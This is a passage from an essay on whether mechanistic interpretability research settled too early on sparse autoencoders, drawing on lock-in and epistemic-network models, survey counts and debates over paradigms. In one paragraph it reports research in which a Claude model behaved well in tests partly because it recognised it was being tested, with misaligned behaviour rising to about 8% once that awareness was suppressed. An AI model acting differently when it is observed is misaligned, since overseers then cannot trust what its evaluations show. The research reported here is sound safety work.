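Several of these approaches also depend on work done within the framing. Arora and colleagues took their agreement benchmark from research on SAE circuits and their Dallas example from research on attribution graphs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used attribution graphs to confirm what they had inferred from their descriptions about a misreported calculation, and compared other descriptions with SAE latents. Some researchers have worked both within the framing and on alternatives to it. Leo Gao led OpenAI's study of SAEs on GPT-4 before working on sparse weights, and Subhash Kantamneni led the comparison of SAEs with probes on 113 datasets before helping to lead the work on natural language autoencoders. The success of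 these alternatives is therefore weak evidence about what researchers would have found if they had never adopted the framing.

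## How far the field concentrated, and whether it did so too early

Several of these alternatives predate the first SAEs for language models, so if researchers neglected them, it was not because the ideas didn't exist yet. Economists and philosophers of science have modeled how a field can neglect a good idea even when nobody in it is careless, and their models help identify what to look for in the record.

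### How a community can settle too soon

Some technologies become more useful as more people adopt them, which economists call increasing returns. For example, a railway gains more from a track gauge that its neighbours also use, as the encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* points out. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) asked what happens when two such technologies compete.

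A simple model shows how a field can concentrate on one method. Suppose researchers enter the field one at a time and choose between methods A and B. Half of them prefer A by 5 points and the other half prefer B by 5 points. Each earlier adopter adds 1 point to a method's value by leaving behind code, tutorials and reviewers who understand it. As long as neither method leads by more than 5 adopters, newcomers choose the one they prefer, and the lead changes at random. Once A leads by 6, even people who would prefer B choose A, so the lead can only grow. One method reaches a lead of 6 after 36 newcomers on average, and either is equally likely to do so, regardless of which would have been better with a thousand adopters.

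Arthur concluded that chance events can lock an economy into a technology that may not be the most efficient, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies do not easily reverse this. Expectations can make the problem worse, because a doctoral student who expects everyone to be using A in three years has a reason to learn A now.

Arthur's adopters choose what suits them, while scientists also try to find out which option is better. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled this as a bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses between slot machines and learns about a machine only by playing it. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) gives an example with four medical researchers. They know how well an old treatment works but differ on the chance that a new one is better, which they put at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each uses the treatment they favour, so only the last two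 test the new one.

Suppose the new treatment is better. Each test still has a 40% chance of a disappointing result, compared with 60% if the treatment were worse. There is a 16% chance (0.4 × 0.4) that both first-round tests have disappointing results. If everyone sees both results, each researcher multiplies their odds that the new treatment is better by (0.4/0.6)², or 0.44. The most optimistic researcher's confidence falls from 66% to 46%. All four now prefer the old treatment, so nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. If the optimist had seen only their own result, their confidence would have fallen to 56%, and they would have kept testing.

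The risk grows if the four continue for many rounds. If they share every result, they eventually abandon the better treatment with probability 4/9, or 44%. If they never communicate, the two who began testing it both give up with probability 2/3 × 4/9, or 30%. But the two sceptics then never learn about the new treatment, even if it works.

In medicine, for example, a 1954 study of more than 1,000 stomach biopsies found no bacteria, but it used a stain that shows the relevant species poorly. Most researchers then dropped the correct idea that bacteria cause ulcers, and did not seriously return to it until the late 1970s.

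In Zollman's simulations, groups with fewer lines of communication were slower but more likely to reach the truth. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that this holds only in a narrow range of conditions. Zollman's better option succeeded 50.1% of the time and the other 50%. In groups of ten with 1,000 trials per person in each round, the benefit of communicating less fell below two percentage points when the better option succeeded 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. Larger groups also gained little from communicating less. With 100 people and Zollman's original success rates, a fully connected group found the better option in 99.12% of runs and took 20 rounds on average. A group in which each person heard only from two neighbours always found it but took 1,977 rounds.

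Isolation therefore helps only when there are few researchers, little data and options that are hard to tell apart. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues see better remedies, such as stubborn or exploratory researchers who keep testing an unpopular option, or a rule against settling the question before enough data are in. In all the models they discuss, including Zollman's 2010 extension, a community does better if its members disagree for a while before they converge. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, add that anything that keeps a community diverse can also do harm by delaying agreement on a theory that works. They favour having funding bodies coordinate how effort is spread.

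Mechanistic interpretability in 2023 resembled the difficult case in some ways. The community was small, and several popular scores could barely distinguish a trained dictionary from a partly random one. But nobody can assign the field a success rate or a batch size, so the models show only what could have happened. They also show that researchers can abandon a method too early, as well as adopt one too early. If linear probes are the familiar option and SAEs the new one, Zollman's researchers go wrong by giving up on SAEs after a run of bad results. That error is harder to detect than overuse, because an abandoned method stops producing evidence about itself.

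### The case for a shared framework

Thomas Kuhn gave the best-known argument for concentrating effort. He held that ordinary science depends on a paradigm, or shared framework. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that a paradigm supplies scientists with puzzles to solve. People who agree on the basics can build on each other's results and work on details that would otherwise seem too minor to study. A framework also makes its own failures easier to see, because people notice an anomaly only if they had a precise expectation.

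The history of SAEs fits this account quite well. Absorption is a fault that researchers would find only by studying latents closely and expecting them to behave like clean features. Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle in GPT-2 by grouping SAE latents. If researchers had been divided among ten methods in 2023, they might have taken longer to learn what was wrong with any of them.

Kuhn's argument supports agreeing on a framework for a time, but it doesn't establish when researchers know enough to choose one or how many people should work outside it.

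### Counting papers and people

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) gives the most useful count. It sorts the year's papers and posts by approach and estimates how many full-time researchers work on each. The survey's web page *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)* lists 14 approaches that study a model's internals.

| Approach | Papers and posts | Estimated full-time staff |
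|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding (mostly SAEs and transcoders) | 44 | 50–100 |
| Reverse engineering | 33 | 100–200 |
| Other interpretability | 19 | 30–60 |
| Activation engineering (steering) | 15 | 20–100 |
| Learning dynamics | 14 | 10–50 |
| Representation structure and geometry | 13 | 10–50 |
| Data attribution | 12 | 30–60 |
| Monitoring concepts | 11 | 50–100 |
| Lie and deception detectors | 11 | 10–50 |
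| Extracting latent knowledge | 9 | 20–40 |
| Model diffing (comparing a model before and after fine-tuning) | 9 | 10–30 |
| Human inductive biases | 6 | 4 |
| Causal abstractions | 3 | 10–30 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 3 | 30–60 |

Sparse coding has the longest list, with 44 of 202 entries, or 22%. Its share of staff is smaller, about 13% using the low estimates and 11% using the high ones. Sparse coding produced roughly two and a half times as many papers per researcher as reverse engineering, so counting papers exaggerates how much of the field's effort went into it. One likely reason for the difference is that studying a published SAE takes less time than developing a new method.

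These numbers are rough. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry, is not expert in most of the areas, and used only public information. Some papers and some people, such as Leo Gao, appear under two headings. A place on the list is also not an endorsement, since the 44 entries include the studies that found SAEs inconsistent across random seeds, worse than simple probes, and unable to find canonical units.

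How concentrated the field was also depends on which assumption one counts. Steering, concept monitoring and lie detection often rely on directions in activation space, even when they use no dictionary. Adding those three to sparse coding gives 81 entries, or 40%, although some of the added papers use other methods. By this measure, the field was more committed to directions than to SAEs. Among the approaches that drop more of the framing, causal abstraction has three entries, and the reverse engineering list includes three papers on parameter decomposition.

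A count from a single year can't show a trend, and 2025 was probably not the peak, since a major laboratory reduced its SAE work that March. Smith described a "dominant paradigm" in 2024, but no comparable count exists for that year to test the claim.

The field was also growing quickly. Its main workshop received 143 submissions in 2024, 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026, although AI-written papers inflate the last number. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* that the 2025 event drew over 600 attendees. These figures don't measure the field's variety. In a field that more than doubles in a year, an approach can gain people while its share falls. Newcomers also tend to start with whatever has the best tutorials.

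### Shared tools

SAEs had the kind of increasing returns that Arthur described. Training good ones takes a lot of compute, but anyone can reuse them. In 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, more than 400 SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. Neuronpedia, a public website, lets people type in a sentence and see which latents activate. SAEBench, from 2025, scores SAEs on a standard set of tests. With these resources, a student could start a project on SAEs in an afternoon, while someone interested in parameter decomposition would first have had to make the method work.

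The availability of SAEs influenced what researchers chose to study. A large share of SAE experiments used Gemma 2 models, including many that were critical of SAEs, and *CLaS-Bench* could test SAEs only at the few layers of Llama for which someone had published them. A benchmark for SAEs also favors small improvements to SAEs, because it makes new designs easy to compare but is of little use for methods without a dictionary. MIB, a benchmark from the same year, is broader and compares SAE latents with neurons and with the rotations used in causal abstraction.

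The same tools also made it easier to find evidence against SAEs. Outside groups could test SAEs on detection, steering and unlearning without training their own, and when several groups use the same SAEs, a disappointing result is harder to blame on bad training. Farrell and colleagues' test on hazardous knowledge, which had given mixed results, became part of SAEBench, as Smith and colleagues note, so later designs were measured on it too. In Arthur's model, adoption only makes a technology more attractive, but the wide adoption of SAEs also produced the evidence that drove some people away.

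### DeepMind's change of direction

DeepMind's interpretability team, which had helped to concentrate the field on SAEs, made the clearest statement that this had gone too far. The team made SAEs a lower priority in March 2025, after its probing experiments and similar results elsewhere, and Smith and colleagues speculated that the community was "somewhat over invested in SAEs". They reasoned that such a large investment made most sense if SAEs might transform every other part of interpretability. They now thought this unlikely, so they believed the field should invest less in SAEs, even though SAEs still had uses.

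The statement carries some weight because it went against the team's own earlier work, but it was a judgement about what to do next and does not show that the original bet was unreasonable. Smith and colleagues also said it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one. They still valued research on why SAEs fail, but wanted less effort spent on small gains in the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. They were open to returning to SAEs if someone made significant progress on the core problems.

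Later that year, Google DeepMind's team was more critical of its own record in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The paper says the team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and made "significant tactical errors". It had measured progress by reconstruction and sparsity, but could not infer from a lower error what SAEs could do. In the first six months after Anthropic's "Towards Monosemanticity", the team learned little about whether SAEs could make any activation interpretable. It learned much more once it tested SAEs on tasks where they could clearly fail.

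This is the best evidence that the field moved too early, in the sense that researchers committed to a method before deciding what result would change their minds. Linear probes were familiar and took little compute, so labs with their own SAEs could have compared them with probes in early 2024. Outside groups had a better excuse, because good public SAEs for a capable chat model became widely available only with Gemma Scope in mid-2024.

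The team's new approach is to choose a concrete safety problem, find a task on a current model that tracks progress on it, and try the simplest methods first. Its main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown no misaligned behaviour in tests, partly because it detected it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not do better.

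The DeepMind team calls complete reverse engineering "one bet among several" and does not say that others should stop pursuing it. But it wants to judge this work by results on tasks too, and it values work that becomes useful within about ten years, especially within two to five. This standard would have exposed the weaknesses of SAEs sooner, but it could also screen out immature methods. Parameter decomposition had been demonstrated only on toy networks in early 2025 and would have failed almost any test on a modern model. If most of the field adopted this standard, the field could narrow again, this time around probes and steering vectors, which also assume linearity.

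### Rejecting the project, and defending it

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott objected to the field's basic aim, not only to SAEs. They argued that this aim was why years of work had produced little practical insight. In their view, neural networks are complex systems, like the weather or a brain, which people rarely understand by tracing every part. An explanation short enough for a person to follow may have to leave out most of what a very large model does. They recommended working from the top down, starting with patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to concepts such as honesty.

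If Hendrycks and Hiscott are right, replacing SAEs with another way of finding parts would not help much, and the field narrowed when it decided to look for small parts at all. But a disappointing decade doesn't show that the aim is impossible. In the attribution-graph work and the line-break study, researchers found specific mechanisms and then confirmed them by changing the model. Hendrycks and Hiscott's alternative also has more in common with the features-and-circuits framing than their language suggests. Top-down methods give up circuits and complete lists of features, but they usually still represent a concept as a direction in activation space.

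Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the ambitious aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argued that researchers were finding steadily simpler and more faithful circuits, and pointed to his team's weight-sparse models as an example. This defence doesn't depend on SAEs, so someone can reject them and still want to understand a whole network. Much of the argument in 2025 was therefore about how complete an explanation should be, which is a separate question from the five assumptions about what an explanation should be made of. The disagreement was prominent enough that Lee and Arcuschin Moreno designed their next workshop around a debate between the pragmatic and ambitious approaches.

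### Whether the field already had a paradigm

Olah and colleagues called interpretability close to pre-paradigmatic in 2020. Sharkey (2025) disagrees in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, arguing that the field inherited a paradigm from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the study of thought through networks of simple units. It took from them the ideas that networks represent things and that representations can be spread over many neurons or superimposed, along with many of its methods. Neuroscientists were finding the stimuli that most excite a cell in 1959, and they have long disabled parts of brains to see what changes.

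Within this paradigm, Sharkey describes two waves. The first, from about 2012 to 2021, showed that deep networks contain interpretable structure, but it had difficulty with polysemantic neurons. The second began in 2022 with the toy models of superposition and adopted sparse dictionary learning as its solution. By 2025 it had its own unsolved problems, including the lack of a satisfactory definition of "feature", multidimensional features, feature splitting and feature absorption. Sharkey thinks a crisis then began, finally triggered by DeepMind's negative results. He adds that a crisis in Kuhn's sense doesn't require everyone to be unhappy, and that good work continued within the second wave.

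On this account, the field began to narrow decades before *Zoom In*. Sharkey's history also contains a delay with a different cause: interpretability researchers borrowed too little from neuroscience. Neuroscientists had published a sparse coding method in 1996 and had described neurons with mixed responses perhaps as early as 1998. Interpretability researchers recognised polysemantic neurons as a serious obstacle around 2018 but did not apply sparse coding to the problem until 2022.

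Adam Shai, who worked on the geometry of belief states, agreed in the comments that neuroscience had probably not supplied the right framework. He offered as weak evidence that language models are far easier to experiment on than brains, yet the inherited approach had led to only limited progress. But he questioned whether parameter decomposition, Sharkey's candidate for a third wave, was very different from the second. When he replaced "parameter" with "activation" in part of Sharkey's description, it still more or less made sense. He also asked what researchers should do differently if the field has a poor paradigm rather than none.

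Sharkey answered that he had not called parameter decomposition a new paradigm, and that a method designed to solve problems in the second wave will naturally resemble that wave. He saw no reason to expect the next framework to differ much from current ideas. On Shai's last question, he doubted that the label affects what people should do, and thought knowing more neuroscience would have saved the field some time, but not much.

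Another commenter, with a background in neuroscience, thought the resemblance was weaker than Sharkey claimed. Many of the shared ideas date from a period when neuroscience, psychology and AI overlapped heavily, and scientists in almost every field disable part of a system to see what happens. This makes "inherited paradigm" a loose description, so it is hard to use as evidence about when the field narrowed.

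Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe tell the history differently in *Mechanistic?* (2024). They point out that "mechanistic interpretability" can refer to a kind of method or to a community. Researchers in natural language processing had studied the internals of language models for years before a second community, with close ties to AI safety, adopted the word "mechanistic". The two groups often published in different places, and the newer one sometimes overlooked or rediscovered earlier results. A commenter on Sharkey's post made a harsher criticism, saying that the failure of SAE latents surprised no one who knew the wider literature and that the community should ask why it took so long to notice.

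Any estimate of concentration depends on which of the communities Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish is counted. The safety-oriented community moved quickly from neurons to SAEs, but the wider community studying the internals of language models continued to work on probing, causal abstraction and the analysis of syntax throughout. In Zollman's terms, this wider community had the loosely connected groups that protect against early error, though only if the groups eventually read each other's work.

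### Testing for lock-in

If the field was locked in, problems with the framing should have been found late, or made little difference once found. For each assumption, the table lists when it became part of the framing, the first clear difficulty that researchers published, and early work of a kind that doesn't rely on the assumption. The table treats the early reliance on neurons as a separate assumption.

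| Assumption | Taken up | First clear difficulty | Early alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons are often the units | 2020 | 2016: neurons with several meanings | 2022: sparse dictionary learning |
| Linearity | 2020 | 2024: recurrent networks that store by magnitude | 2023: natural language descriptions |
| One-dimensionality | 2020 | 2024: weekday circles in language models | 2021: causal abstraction |
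| Sparsity | 2022 | 2024: most Othello board features missing from SAEs | 2021: causal abstraction |
| A unique set of units | 2023 | 2023: feature splitting | 2021: causal abstraction |
| Activations are what to decompose | 2023 | 2025: features of the activations that the model does not use | 2022: networks trained to be readable |

The dates are debatable. For example, small networks that do modular arithmetic with circles were known in 2022, and the toy models paper described nonlinear storage that year without finding it in a trained network. But small changes to the dates would not alter the general pattern. For most of the assumptions, an alternative existed before the first clear difficulty, so dissatisfied researchers could turn to it.

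Problems with SAEs came to light quickly. Anthropic's "Towards Monosemanticity" itself reported feature splitting in October 2023. Engels and colleagues published the weekday circles in May 2024, and DeepMind announced its change of priorities in March 2025. Several leading SAE researchers then moved to other methods. In Arthur's model, nobody leaves the winning technology, so this was not lock-in as he defined it.

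The weaker criticism that the framing delayed other work by a few years is more accurate. Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that researchers could train networks without superposition, but the major result on weight-sparse transformers came only in 2025. Such models take a lot of compute to train, which explains part of that gap.

Cost does less to explain why parameter decomposition arrived late, since in 2022 anyone could already have trained the toy networks on which its developers first tested it. If researchers neglected a promising idea because SAEs took up their attention, parameter decomposition is the most likely example. But some of its developers had worked on SAEs first, and the problems they met there helped motivate the new method. Without the SAE work, they might have started on it earlier or never seen the need for it.

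The evidence therefore better supports the claim that the framing delayed other work than the claim that it locked the field in. The avoidable delay seems to have been about a year for comparisons with simple methods and up to two or three years for early work on decomposing weights. The second figure is much less certain, because it depends on what people would have done with the time.

### What nobody has counted

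To learn whether the framing crowded out other ideas, we would need to count the grant applications that funders declined, the papers that reviewers rejected for using an unfamiliar unit of analysis, and the projects that students dropped because no supervisor worked on them. Published papers show only the ideas that survived. Nobody has published a count of the others, so the three 2025 papers on parameter decomposition could mean that few people had thought of the idea or that many had but could not get support.

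Without figures on the proposals funders received and rejected, it is unclear whether a lack of funding held back other approaches. If funders rejected many good proposals for such work, the concentration was worse than the paper counts suggest. If they received hardly any, money was not the obstacle, and the cause would lie earlier, in what newcomers learned to regard as a research question. Arb Research describes the funders of sparse coding as "everyone, roughly", but this does not show what else they were asked to fund and rejected.

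Some of this information probably still exists. The review lists Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, as a supporter of sparse coding, steering, concept monitoring and research on representation geometry. The funder could publish how many interpretability proposals it received each year from 2022 to 2025, by approach, and what share it funded. Workshop organisers could do the same for submissions and acceptances, without naming anyone.
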